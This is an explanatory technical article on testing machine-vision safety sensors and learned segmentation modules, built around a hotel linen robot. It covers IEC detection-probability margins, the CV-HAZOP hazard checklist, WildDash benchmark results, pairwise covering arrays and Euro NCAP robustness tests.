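### A detection probability of 1 − 2.9 × 10⁻⁷

The device must detect each test piece in the detection zone with a probability of at least 1 − 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which allows about one miss in 3.5 million. This requirement concerns the accuracy of distance measurements, and an annex explains that it is unrelated to the probability of a component breaking.

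If a test piece is exactly on the border of the detection zone, random errors put its measured position outside the zone half the time, and the device misses it. The manufacturer therefore adds a margin, called the tolerance zone, in which the device also reacts. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a margin of 5σ reduces the probability of a miss from 0.5 to 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

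For devices that report distances, the annex describes how to find σ. Testers put a grey test piece in the corner of the image at the maximum working distance, at least 50 cm in front of a grey background, and measure its distance 1,000 times. If σ is 8 mm and the average is 12 mm off the true distance, the tolerance zone is 5 × 8 + 12 = 52 mm. Testers must use the distance the device assigns to the whole test piece rather than the distances of single pixels, because the software averages and filters those before it decides whether something is there.

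This margin then goes into the distance between the machine and the edge of the detection zone. For a device that detects whole bodies, the calculation is

S₀ = 1,600 × T + 850 + C + d

in millimetres, where T is the time in seconds that the whole system needs to stop the machine, C is the tolerance zone and d is the size of the test piece. The figure of 1,600 is a walking speed in millimetres per second and 850 is the reach of an arm. If the machine stops in 0.3 seconds, the distance is 480 + 850 + 52 + 200 = 1,582 mm. A camera with twice the random error needs 40 mm more floor space to give the same protection.

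The manufacturer calculates this miss rate, which is too low to observe in 1,000 measurements, by assuming that the errors are normally distributed. For an arbitrary distribution, a margin of five standard deviations guarantees only that misses occur less than once in 26 measurements. Matching errors on a repeating pattern are not normally distributed, because they jump by a whole period. The 1,000 measurements use a plain background, so they would not reveal such jumps. The calculated miss rate is therefore credible only if the analysis of patterns has already ruled them out.

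### Why the reasoning holds for a fixed device

Knowing the algorithm lets engineers draw conclusions about conditions they haven't tested. The signal-to-noise ratio of an edge increases with both contrast and light. If a device that relies on edges detects a test piece at the lowest contrast and in the dimmest light, it should also detect the piece at higher levels, at least until the pixels saturate, so testers don't have to try every level in between.

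The device's fixed position also helps. The installer knows how far away the floor is, so a surface that appears below it must be an error. There is usually one background, and the manufacturer can tell customers which kinds are unsuitable. When the result is uncertain, the device can switch the machine off, which is safe and tolerable for people nearby.

The specification does not cover moving installations or complex classification of objects. It also lists colour techniques, changing backgrounds, a horizontal view and outdoor use as conditions that may require further tests. Several of these limits are relevant to the linen robot, which moves its camera, passes a new background every few metres, uses colour and has to classify what it sees.

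### The same steps on the linen robot

The first problem is that standard test pieces may not show how well the module detects real objects. The robot's module learned from pictures of real floors that probably included no grey ball on a stick. It might miss the ball and detect every leg, or the reverse, so the maker has to test with real shoes, bags and cables. There are far more of these than standard test pieces.

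Testing only the extremes doesn't work either, because no formula guarantees that detection improves steadily with contrast. A learned module might find a black rucksack and a white one on grey vinyl but miss a brown one, perhaps because most brown patches in its training images were stains. The range of 1 to 20 cm for pattern periods came from the baseline and the matching rule. A module that labels single images has neither, so its maker also cannot calculate which carpets are the worst.

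The five-sigma calculation fails for a different reason. A module that labels a rucksack "floor" has failed to detect it, rather than measured its position slightly wrongly. If a tester takes 1,000 pictures without moving the robot or the rucksack, the pictures and most of the module's answers will be almost identical. The spread in the answers shows how sensitive the module is to camera noise, but almost nothing about how it will perform with another rucksack or on another floor, which are the maker's main sources of uncertainty.

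The time limits would also have to change. A fixed device may take up to five seconds to react when a pattern weakens its detection. At 1 m/s, the linen robot would travel 5 m in that time.

The requirement to fail safely outside the limits is harder to meet, because the robot must first detect that it is outside them. A stereo device can check for this by measuring how dark the image is and how close the second-best match came to the best. A learned module's own probabilities are a poor substitute for these measurements, because the module can assign a high probability to a wrong answer about a carpet medallion.

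In 2017, Ingibergsson, Kraft and Schultz proposed a partial remedy for farm robots in *Explicit Image Quality Detection Rules for Functional Safety in Computer Vision*. They argue that learned classifiers are hard to certify because certifiers often review code, and it is hard to prove from the code that a classifier is reliable. They therefore add simple rules that check whether an image is usable before it reaches the learned part. One rule detects overexposure by finding the largest connected area of nearly white pixels. Another detects blur by comparing the image before and after a filter that keeps only fine detail. The rules classify each image as good, bad or a warning, so that the robot can slow down or stop. The team tested the rules on 406 images from a stereo camera on farm machinery, which they had rated by hand.

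This restores part of the two-level criterion. An engineer can work out the worst case for a rule about white pixels, much as for a stereo matcher, and then test it. But the rules protect the module only against bad images, and many of the linen robot's likely errors occur on good ones. A sharp, evenly lit picture of a medallion carpet, for example, would pass all such checks.

### Later editions and IEC TS 62998

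The latest edition of IEC TS 61496-4-3 appears to be the one from September 2022. It replaced a 2015 edition, mainly to adapt or remove clauses that IEC 61496-1, the general standard for these devices, had incorporated in 2020.

Where this specification has no suitable provision, it refers manufacturers to IEC TS 62998-1 (2019), which covers all kinds of sensors that protect people. Its scope is much closer to the linen robot's situation because it includes outdoor use, use in public places and sensors that classify objects. It notes that a sensor in a public place may have to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands as well as people, and it has an annex on children's body sizes. However, it deals only with protecting people, so it does not cover damage to a guest's laptop bag.

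Both documents are technical specifications, which IEC publishes when a subject is still developing or its members cannot agree on a full standard. A draft that would make IEC TS 62998-1 a full international standard appears in a Slovenian catalogue as IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026). Voting on the draft closed on 1 May 2026, and the catalogue lists publication for September 2027. Its changes include new provisions on security vulnerabilities and on the use of models during design, installation and operation.

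IEC TS 62998-3 (2023) gives guidance on particular sensors and algorithms. For cameras that find depth by triangulation, such as stereo cameras, it requires manufacturers to consider repeating structures and low contrast. For moving sensors, they must also consider the sensor's speed and how an object's physical properties can change with the sensor's position. For example, a vinyl floor can look matt from one end of a corridor and mirror-like from the other. The document also has separate flowcharts for algorithms based on requirements and algorithms based on training data.

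It also provides for places that the manufacturer doesn't know. The manufacturer must either derive the relevant objects and their properties from the intended use, as far as is reasonably practical, or provide a procedure for whoever installs or uses the sensor to identify them on site. For the linen robot, an installer could walk through each new hotel with a checklist of carpets, mirrors and windows. This is a sensible approach, but the manufacturer can only write the checklist if it knows which properties of a carpet cause its module to fail.

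## How are hazards identified for a learned module?

The maker of a learned module has to start with a broad list of things that could go wrong and then test which of them do, because no formula predicts which carpets will mislead the module. *CV-HAZOP* provides a large public list of this kind and is named after hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry.

In a HAZOP, analysts divide a system into parts and list the parameters that describe each part. They then combine every parameter with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", and work out what each combination could mean. In a chemical plant, "flow" and "reverse" might mean that liquid runs back from a reactor into a storage tank. Many combinations yield nothing useful, but going through all of them makes analysts consider cases they would otherwise skip.

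Safety engineers also use fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to its causes. CV-HAZOP uses HAZOP instead because analysts can apply it when they start out knowing little about the system, which is roughly the position of anyone testing a learned module.

### Seven locations and seventeen guide words

The analysis follows light on its way to the vision software. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, bounces off objects and reaches a camera, and an algorithm then processes the picture. The team calls these stages locations. There are seven, because single objects and relations between objects count separately, as do the camera's optics and its electronics. Together they have 52 parameters. The medium's parameters, for example, are its transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles.

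Seven of the guide words are standard in any HAZOP. The team added ten for space and time, such as "spatial periodic" and "close". This gave 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. Some had several meanings and others had none, so the final list had 947 entries. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine computer vision experts spent a year on the work. At least three people covered each location, and the group then compared their results.

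The table paraphrases three entries from the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* and applies each to the linen robot.

| Location, parameter and guide word | Entry in the checklist | Version for the linen robot |
|---|---|---|
| Object, texture, "as well as" | A texture resembles the outline of another object, so the software reports an object that isn't there | A dark carpet medallion has the outline of a bag, and the robot stops |
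| Light sources, position, "behind" | Light comes from behind the camera, so small irregularities the colour of their surroundings may go undetected | With a window behind the robot, the module misses a folded sheet on pale vinyl |
| Objects, reflectance, "close" | A reflecting object is closer to the camera than expected, so the software takes the mirrored scene for real | A polished lobby floor reflects a chair, and the robot stops in front of the reflection |

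To get from the entry about light to the folded sheet, the maker asks what small irregularity in a hotel could be the colour of its surroundings, then works out where the light must be to hide it. With a window behind the robot, the sheet's shadow falls on the far side, where the camera can hardly see it. The entry mentions neither sheets nor vinyl, so someone who had never watched housekeeping staff work might go through all 947 entries without thinking of a sheet on the floor.

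Zendel's *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023) calls this rewriting "concretization". Experts and users of the particular application drop the entries in the generic list that don't fit and reword the others.

Dropping entries from the hazard list is harder to justify for a learned module. One entry warns that a repeating texture makes stereo software calculate wrong depths. The linen robot's module labels single images and does no stereo matching, so this explanation doesn't apply to it. But the module could still have trouble with repeating textures for another reason, perhaps because few of its training floors had them. It seems safer to keep the condition on the list and drop only the explanation.

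There are also fewer separate hazards than entries, because many entries only refer to other entries and a few contain only the word "MISSING".

### How much of the list do existing datasets cover?

The CV-HAZOP team first tried the checklist on stereo matching, using three sets of test images that researchers commonly use to rank algorithms. The two Middlebury sets show indoor scenes, and KITTI shows streets filmed from a car. Six experts sorted the 947 entries. They judged 552 irrelevant to the task and could not decide on 106 from the images alone. They then searched each dataset for at least one example of each of the remaining 289.

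| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% |

The number of images is a poor way to judge a test set. The newer Middlebury set has fewer image pairs than the older one but many more hazards, and KITTI has over eight times as many pairs as the newer Middlebury set but only a third more hazards. Most of the hazards the experts found involved overexposure, underexposure, lack of texture or one object hiding another. All three sets lacked many effects of multiple light sources, the air and the sensor.

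A hazard counted as covered if it appeared once, however mildly. The percentages are therefore generous to the datasets.

The team also checked whether the listed hazards cause errors. Annotators outlined hazardous areas in the images. Six stereo algorithms then processed the images, and the team counted a pixel as wrong if its disparity was missing or off by more than two pixels. In all 18 combinations of algorithm and dataset, the error rate was higher inside the outlines than over the whole image, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23, with a median of about 1.6.

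Small areas might have given unusual results because of their size, so the team repeated the count with boxes of the same size in random places. These boxes had about the same error rate as whole images, so the hazards probably made the difference. The KITTI results are less reliable. The laser scanner that supplied the correct depths also worked poorly on reflections and dark materials, and only 37% of the pixels inside the outlines had a correct depth to compare with, versus over 90% in the Middlebury sets.

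This is good evidence that experts with a checklist can identify difficult places, but much weaker evidence that they can identify all of them. Suppose the outlines cover 10% of the pixels (an invented figure) and the error rate inside them is 1.6 times the average. The outlines then contain 16% of the wrong pixels, and the other 84% lie outside them. Some of those pixels would belong to unmarked examples of listed hazards, since the annotators did not have to mark every example. The published ratios don't show how many would not belong to any listed hazard.

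### WildDash: from stereo matching to learned segmentation

These stereo algorithms worked by rules that the experts understood. In 2018, *WildDash*, by Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, applied the checklist to a harder case, using it to build a test for neural networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The linen robot's module does a similar task.

The team could not find enough images to test each hazard separately, and it often couldn't tell causes apart. For example, movement or poor focus may blur a picture. The team therefore merged the relevant entries into ten groups, including blur, overexposure, underexposure, particles such as rain and fog, dirt or reflections on the windscreen, and "coverage", meaning anything that changes the look of the road surface. It selected 211 images from dashcam videos shot around the world, 141 of them for a benchmark with unpublished answers,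 and rated each hazard in each image as absent, low or high.

The score is intersection over union, averaged over all labels. For a label such as "road", this is the number of pixels that have the label in both the model's output and the correct answer, divided by the number that have it in either.

Three versions of the same network showed how much the choice of training places matters. The first, trained on about 3,000 images of central European cities, scored 63.8% on other images from that collection but 15.4% on the WildDash benchmark. The second, trained on about the same number of images from around the world, scored 27.4% on WildDash. The third, trained on six times as many of the worldwide images, scored only 29.8%. This suggests that the linen robot's maker would gain more from photographing more buildings than from taking more photographs in the same ones.

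The team measured the impact of a hazard with this formula:

impact = 1 − min(S_low, S_high) / max(S_none, S_low)

S_none, S_low and S_high are the scores on images where the hazard is absent, low or high. For overexposure, the best version of the network scored 32.2%, 23.5% and 17.0%, which gives an impact of 0.47. The formula can never give a negative number, because S_low appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The network scored 32.8% on badly blurred images, slightly better than its 31.0% on sharp ones, yet blur received an impact of 0.08. A benchmark that uses this formula alone therefore cannot show that a listed hazard is harmless.

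*Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues, 2022) kept the formula but added a statistical test of whether each difference could be due to chance. Its dataset, WildDash2, has 5,032 scenes. It used a different network and a stricter score that also requires the model to separate one car or person from the next. For seven of the ten groups, the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. The table shows six of these seven beside the 2018 results.

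| Hazard | 2018: score without it | 2018: score when severe | 2022: impact | 2022: impact after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 32.2% | 17.0% | 15.7% | 6.7% |
| Underexposure | 31.5% | 20.8% | 28.4% | 11.0% |
| Road coverage | 29.0% | 26.6% | 46.6% | 21.0% |
| Particles | 30.2% | 29.3% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Blur | 31.0% | 32.8% | 22.6% | 15.5% |
| Windscreen | 31.8% | 27.8% | 28.7% | 26.3% |

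Overexposure had the largest impact in 2018 but only the sixth largest in 2022, when road coverage ranked first. The 2018 groups were small, so chance may explain part of the change, and the images and scores also differed. Still, it would be unwise to apply one network's hazard ranking to another. An unfamiliar surface under the vehicle is the closest thing in either study to an unfamiliar carpet, and in 2022 it lowered the network's score by almost half.

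The extra training on WildDash2 images more than halved the impact of road coverage but barely changed the windscreen's. The score on ordinary street images fell from 35.1% to 34.1%. A maker that retrains its module therefore has to measure the hazards again.

Both benchmarks also include negative tests, in which the correct response is to report that the image is unusable. The 2018 set had 15, such as an upside-down street, a white wall seen from close up and the inside of an aquarium. Zendel explains in his thesis that ordinary scoring discourages this response, because a guess can only raise the score while reporting failure earns nothing. In the 2018 tests, the network's confidence was clearly lower on altered and irrelevant images, which might help a system to recognise them. For the linen robot, a negative test might be a towel over the lens. Such tests serve the same purpose as the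 factory-camera tests outside the stated limits.

### Working back from accidents and places

A checklist of visual hazards covers errors in the picture or its interpretation, while ISO 21448 covers what the vehicle then does. A visual hazard becomes a triggering condition only if the resulting error makes the whole system behave dangerously. The 2019 edition of the standard called these conditions "triggering events", and Zendel and colleagues give overexposure and weather as examples.

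For the linen robot, a bag that matches the floor is a triggering condition if nothing else on the robot detects the bag. If a working bumper stops the robot gently on contact, mistaking the bag for floor may be harmless. The maker can look for such cases with a fault tree, which starts from "robot hits a bag at full speed" and works back to the conditions needed for this to happen. The module has to label the bag "floor", and the bag has to lie below the beam of any laser scanner. These conditions point to flat, soft bags, which a list organised by light and lenses would not single out.

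Taxonomies of operational design domains (ODDs) provide another starting point. ISO 34503, a standard for automated driving, divides an ODD into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as traffic. It classifies what is present but doesn't identify what might go wrong. A similar outline for hotels would include floor coverings, lamps, windows, furniture, cleaning and guests. It could remind the maker of things people don't usually think of as visual hazards, such as wet floors and yellow warning signs under "cleaning", or perhaps a Christmas tree that stands in the lobby for one month a year under "furniture".

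### Learning from test results and complaints

Test results can reveal difficult conditions that nobody listed. WildDash labels each image with the kind of place it shows as well as its hazards. None of the ten hazard groups is called "tunnel", but the network scored only 19.6% in tunnels, compared with 31.3% in cities. The paper suggests that this was partly because of dim light and uniform walls, but also because tunnels were rare in the training data.

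Inspecting a scene can't reveal whether its conditions were rare in training, because that depends on the data used to train the module. The checklist includes one such case, in which software may miss objects under a light source with an unusual spectrum because the scene differs from those used in training. A maker could look for more cases by sorting its results by building, floor type, time of day and anything else it has recorded. However, if it tries enough ways of sorting, some group will do badly by chance, so a suspicious result needs to be confirmed with fresh images. The method also can't find conditions that are missing from the data, such as the mirrored lift lobby that none of the maker's buildings had.

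Software can help people search large collections for hazards they already know. The WildDash2 team trained a classifier for each of ten hazard groups and reports that this cut the work of finding interesting images about tenfold for six of them. The classifiers are less suitable as proof that a hazard is absent. The overexposure classifier was right on 91.4% of images, but most images had no overexposure, and it rated 27 of the 90 validation images with severe overexposure as having none. The classifiers also can't identify hazards outside the ten groups. Language models and automated search can be used to find new hazards, but they have their own problems.

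Field reports contain details that are hard to think of at a desk, such as the phantom rings around Dusty Robotics' robots. The checklist includes part of the cause, which is that software may mistake a projected pattern for a real texture, especially on smooth surfaces of one colour. But the rings appeared only when the cameras were also misaligned and the robot was turning. In a HAZOP, analysts mostly consider one deviation at a time, so they can easily miss combinations like this.

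Complaints are an unreliable measure of how often a module fails. When a robot stops for no reason in a busy corridor, it annoys people and somebody reports it, but nobody notices if the module misses a shoe and the robot happens to pass beside it. Nuisance failures will therefore fill the maker's records long before dangerous failures do, and the maker has to compare recorded images with correct labels to find the failures nobody reported.

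### Can a list of hazards be complete?

All these methods depend on somebody noticing and naming a condition. A learned module may fail because of something that has no name, such as a particular combination of carpet colour, camera height and chair legs that happens to resemble something in its training data. The depth models that flattened an unusual bump on a desk failed in good light on an ordinary surface, so an engineer going through the guide words might never have thought to test that desk.

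*CV-HAZOP* presents its checklist as exhaustive enough to "ensure completeness of test datasets". Later work from the same group is more cautious. Zendel writes in 2023 that test data can never completely match the open world, and the WildDash2 paper accepts that no task description can include every variation. By then the checklist had 1,470 entries, over 50% more than in 2015. Some of the growth may come from splitting old entries, but the first version still seems unlikely to have been complete.

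A deeper difficulty is knowing which images an entry represents. Zendel and colleagues propose treating all images with glare as an equivalence class, so that a few of them can represent the rest. They hope to replace a million kilometres of test driving with the right hundred. This is plausible for a stereo matcher, because a saturated patch makes matching fail in much the same way wherever it appears. A learned module might handle glare on tiles but fail with glare on wood, or detect a shoe beside a bright patch but not a glove. The class then consists of many smaller classes with unknown boundaries, and passing a test in one is little evidence about the others.

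Labelling whole images makes this worse. A test picture with sunlight in its top left corner and a bag at the bottom right would count towards the coverage of glare, even though the glare is nowhere near the bag. WildDash partly allows for this by rating a hazard as high when it affects the appearance of people or vehicles. The linen robot's maker could go further and record, for each obstacle, the floor directly under it, the light on it and the objects touching it.

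Defenders of checklists can reply that an incomplete list is far better than none. A maker with a list can report that it has no picture of wet stone under a skylight, and a customer with a stone lobby can ask for that test. *CV-HAZOP* points out that an uncovered entry also roughly specifies the missing test case. If the list is public, makers can compare their gaps and add the failures they meet in use.

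This reply seems right, provided that nobody treats coverage of the list as coverage of real-world failures. A maker that has tested 90% of the relevant entries has not necessarily tested for 90% of the failures its module will meet, and the two figures could differ widely in either direction.

The maker can get some idea of how incomplete the list is from the module's errors in trials. Suppose trials in a new building produce 40 errors, and engineers find that 31 involve a condition already on the list (these figures are also invented). The other nine suggest how much the list leaves out, at least for buildings like that one.

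The engineers should count a match only if the entry was specific enough for someone to have built the test beforehand, because some entries are broad enough to fit almost anything. One describes an object whose texture is completely different from what the software expects, so that the software confuses it with something else or doesn't recognise it. Nearly every missed bag would match that description in hindsight.

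## How is a list of hazards reduced to tests that can be run?

Suppose the linen robot's maker has cut its checklist to 200 conditions that might occur in a hotel. Building a scene for each condition would take too long to repeat for every new version of the module, and it would still leave out the usual case, in which several conditions occur together. So the maker has to decide which conditions matter most, how severe to make them and which ones to combine.

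Ranking hazards usually starts by multiplying the likelihood of each by its consequence. The table does this for three hazards, with invented figures and on the assumption that the module errs at every encounter.

| Hazard | Hotels that have it | Encounters per day there | Cost of one error | Average daily cost per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark bag on dark matting | 30% | 0.2 | €200 | €12 |
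| Folded sheet on pale vinyl | 60% | 1 | €5 | €3 |
| Medallion carpet | 5% | 200 | €0.10 | €1 |

The carpet comes last because few hotels have one. In a hotel that does, the robot would stop needlessly 200 times a day and the customer would probably send it back. The maker should therefore also rank hazards by what they cost in the hotels that have them, which moves the carpet (€20 a day) above the sheet (€5). Hazards that could injure someone should be left out of this sum, because enough cheap needless stops would outweigh an injury.

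The sum also leaves out how difficult a condition is for the module. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes how Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, chose its harder test conditions. The working group looked for conditions that are relevant to real crashes, challenging for current cars and repeatable by testers. The linen robot's maker can check difficulty with little work by photographing each condition a few dozen times and counting the module's errors. It can then drop the conditions that cause no errors, at least until the module is next retrained.

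### Factors and levels

A factor is one property of the scene that testers can set separately from the others. "Glare" is too vague to be a factor, because it depends on where the window is, how glossy the floor is and whether the lens is clean. The machine's own behaviour, such as the linen robot's speed, can matter too. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) crosses the conditions in an ODD with 21 driving behaviours, such as changing lanes, to generate test scenarios for automated vehicles.

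Here are ten factors the maker might choose, with three levels each. The letters in the first column matter later, when the maker combines the factors.

| Group | Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Floor pattern | Plain | Fine repeat | Large medallions |
| A | Obstacle | Rucksack | Shoe | Folded sheet |
| A | Lens | Clean | Dusty | Smeared |
| B | Light on the floor | 300 lx | 100 lx | 30 lx |
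| B | Contrast of obstacle with floor | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| B | Robot speed | 0.3 m/s | 0.6 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| C | Floor gloss | Matt | Satin | Polished |
| C | Objects near the obstacle | None | Chair legs | Trolley |
| D | Window glare | None | Window to one side | Low sun ahead |
| D | Obstacle's place in the picture | Centre | Edge | Corner |

Level 3 should be the probable worst case, so "polished" has to be defined by a gloss value. The maker could visit hotels with a gloss meter, record the glossiest floor on the robot's likely route in each, and set level 3 at the 95th percentile, the value that only one hotel in twenty exceeds. The percentile has to be taken across hotels, not floor area, because if every hotel has a polished lobby that takes up 3% of its floor area, the 95th percentile by area will miss the lobbies.

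A small survey may include no hotels from the top 5%. The chance that at least one of n randomly chosen hotels is in that group is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% for 20 hotels and 95% for 59.

Hazard levels that are each probable can be improbable in combination. If gloss, glare and dim light are independent, only one hotel in 8,000 exceeds the 95th percentile on all three. To find a combination that one hotel in twenty exceeds, the maker would set each hazard at a level that about 37% of hotels exceed, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. In real hotels the hazards aren't independent, because polished stone and tall windows tend to occur in the same lobby, so it is worth keeping each hotel's measurements together and building a few test scenes directly from the worst real lobbies.

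Often nobody has done a survey. Some levels can come from published sources, as the light limits for factory cameras came from a standard on workplace lighting. Flooring manufacturers may publish the gloss of their products, and the maker can calculate how low the sun is at a given latitude and date. For other levels, the maker has to rely on estimates from people who know hotels and should record them as estimates.

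Another option is to look for the module's limit instead of guessing which conditions are probable. The maker raises the floor's gloss until the module starts to fail, say at 60 on the gloss meter, and prints that figure in the manual. An installer can then measure the hotel's floor before the robot arrives. This works well for gloss and light, which instruments can measure, but much less well for carpet patterns. It also assumes that the module works in all conditions milder than the one where it starts to fail, which may not be true of a learned module.

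### Ten factors in fifteen tests

Ten factors at three levels give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. At ten minutes each, testing them all would take 410 days without a break.

Most of this effort would be wasted if errors usually come from one condition or from two acting together. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, so there are only 405 pairs of levels to try. A single test covers 45 of them. A set of tests that covers all 405 is called a pairwise covering array.

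For these ten factors, fifteen tests are enough, and the maker can construct them by hand. In the first nine, all the factors in a group take the same level:

| Test | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
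| 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Any two columns of this table contain all nine combinations of levels, so the nine tests cover every pair of factors from different groups. For two factors in the same group, they cover only the cases where both levels are equal. Six more tests cover the unequal cases by giving the first, second and third factors of every group the levels 1-2-3, 1-3-2, 2-1-3, 2-3-1, 3-1-2 and 3-2-1. For groups with two factors, only the first two numbers apply.

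Fifteen may not be the minimum. NIST, the US standards institute, says the smallest size is unknown for most kinds of covering array. Engineers usually take arrays from software or from collections such as NIST's *Covering Array Tables*.

Some pairs may be impossible to build. Test 7 needs a polished floor with medallions, which rules out carpet, so the maker would use printed vinyl. If no such floor existed, the maker would have to remove the pair and rearrange the other tests so that they still covered all the remaining pairs.

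### What fifteen tests miss

The array can miss errors that need three conditions at once. Ten factors have 3,240 triples of levels and each test covers 120, so fifteen tests can cover at most 1,800. In this array, large medallions, 5% contrast and low sun ahead never occur together. A patterned floor with glare and an obstacle that nearly matches it is probably the scene the maker worries about most, so the maker should add that test by hand.

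Covering all triples takes few enough tests to be practical if the maker uses fewer levels. Colbourn, a mathematician who studies these arrays, gives an example that covers every triple of ten two-level factors in thirteen tests. The maker could therefore drop the middle level and get better coverage of combinations with two fewer tests, but it would learn nothing about satin floors or medium contrast. With three levels, covering all triples takes at least 27 tests, because any three factors have 27 combinations.

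There is little reason to expect a learned module to match the percentages often quoted for conventional software, where testing all pairs is said to find about 70% of faults and testing all triples about 90%. In conventional software, a fault is often in a branch of the code that runs only when two settings occur together, and one test that reaches the branch may be enough to expose it. But a learned module may miss 30% of the folded sheets on polished floors and find the rest, depending on details that aren't among the ten factors. One scene with that pair would expose the weakness only 30% of the time, while ten scenes with different sheets and floors would expose it 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97). The suite then has 150 scenes, which is still manageable.

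One severe level can also hide the effects of the others. Each level of each factor appears in five of the fifteen tests. If the smeared lens alone makes the module fail, the maker learns nothing about the carpets and lamps in those five tests. The maker should first test each factor's level 3 alone in an otherwise easy scene, and remove from the array any condition that causes failure.

### Mock-ups, edited pictures and simulation

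The most direct way to turn a condition into a test is to build it. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) shows how exact the instructions must be for two laboratories to build the same scene. For clutter beside a crossing pedestrian, the options include a rubbish bin, two parked bicycles and poles 7, 12 or 23 cm thick. Most of these stand 2.5 m from the car's centreline and 1.0 to 1.5 m from the pedestrian's path. For headlamp glare, a stationary car with dipped headlights faces the test car from the next lane, 1.5 to 2.5 m beyond the pedestrian's path.

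The linen robot's maker could lay sheets of vinyl and carpet in a hall with blinds and movable lamps. Light then scatters in the real lens, and the camera's automatic exposure reacts as it would in a hotel. But laying a floor takes far longer than moving a lamp, so it makes sense to run all the tests for one floor together. The tests also cover only the carpets available in the hall.

Editing existing pictures takes much less work. Software can add blur, noise or frost to thousands of images in minutes, and the correct labels usually stay the same. But the edits start from what the camera recorded, which limits what they can imitate. Brightening a picture doesn't reproduce the exposure change a camera would make in a brighter scene, and darkening it doesn't produce the image noise of a dim corridor unless the software adds that too. For a stereo camera, an artificial reflection has to appear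 in both images with the right disparity. Pasting a bag onto a carpet is riskier still, because the module might detect the cut edge instead of the bag.

Simulation lets testers control every factor, including ones that are hard to arrange physically, such as a low winter sun. It also lets the robot react, so testers can see whether it stops in time. But a pass may depend on how faithfully the software reproduces a polished floor. Testers can check this by building a few of the fifteen scenes physically and seeing whether the module makes the same errors in both versions.

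### Fixing the pass criteria first

Engineers who set the pass mark after seeing a module stop for the medallions in three runs out of ten may decide that three is acceptable. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) avoids this by requiring the manufacturer to predict its car's performance for every combination of speed and impact position before any testing begins. Euro NCAP then verifies a few combinations chosen at random, so the manufacturer cannot tune the car for those few.

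The criteria should also include rules for repeating a failed test. When a car misses its predicted result in an ordinary test, the manufacturer may pay for two more runs, and both must succeed. This protects manufacturers against bad luck, but it also makes the test easier to pass. A car that succeeds in 80% of runs passes with a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8², or 93%.

The linen robot needs criteria for both missed obstacles and false detections, so every scene should be run with the obstacle and again without it. Similarly, if a car travelling at 40 km/h or more slows by over 35 km/h in a Euro NCAP test, the manufacturer has to document that the system rarely brakes without cause on the road.

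None of this determines how good is good enough. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose using people as the yardstick: if a change to a picture doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the module's either. To make this testable, they define the visual change between an original picture x and a changed picture x′ as

Δ(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′)

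where VIF, short for visual information fidelity, is an existing measure of image quality that equals 1 when nothing is lost. If people can't see the change, or it improves the picture, Δ is zero. The team uses this measure instead of the settings of the editing software because one setting can have opposite effects. Brightening helps in a dark picture and harms a bright one.

About 2,000 people then looked for cars in pictures altered in eight ways, including blur, frost and reduced contrast. From their answers, the team estimated how large Δ can get before human performance suffers. For frost, this produced two requirements:

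- The share of pictures the module labels correctly must not fall as long as Δ is at most 0.84.
- The share of pictures that keep their original label must not fall as long as Δ is at most 0.91.

Only the first of these needs correct labels. A module could meet the second by repeating the same mistakes, as Hu, Marsso and colleagues point out in a one-page summary of the work. They also compare the method with CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of pictures artificially degraded at fixed levels of severity. The model that ranked first on that benchmark ranked only fifth at preserving correct answers within the human range. A good average score on degraded pictures is therefore a poor substitute for testing up to a justified limit.

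This is a much better basis for a severity level than an engineer's taste, and it needs no survey of venues. But it has serious gaps for the linen robot. The requirement compares the module only with its own performance on clean pictures, so a module that finds 60% of obstacles in both clean and frosted pictures satisfies it. The thresholds come from an experiment on recognising cars in photographs, so the maker would have to repeat it with bags on floors.

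The measure also suits only hazards that degrade a picture, such as noise or blur. A medallion carpet isn't a degraded version of a plain one, so Δ gives no useful scale for it, even though people are hardly ever fooled by carpets. The team drew its alterations from the hazard checklist CV-HAZOP, but left out entries about time and about several cameras. Editing single images can't reproduce these hazards, which include flickering lamps and mismatches between the two views of a stereo camera.

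A more serious objection is that people also overlook a black bag on black matting, so a module that does no better would meet the requirement and the robot would still hit the bag. Human vision is a reasonable minimum for conditions that people handle easily, but for conditions where people also fail, the maker needs a separate criterion based on the harm a collision does.

### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

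Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has had a large public test programme that adds difficult conditions to standard ones. The standard tests of frontal collisions take place in conditions close to ideal for a camera. Daylight must exceed 2,000 lx, without strong shadows across the test area. The car may not drive towards direct sun, and the background must be plain and free of highly reflective surfaces.

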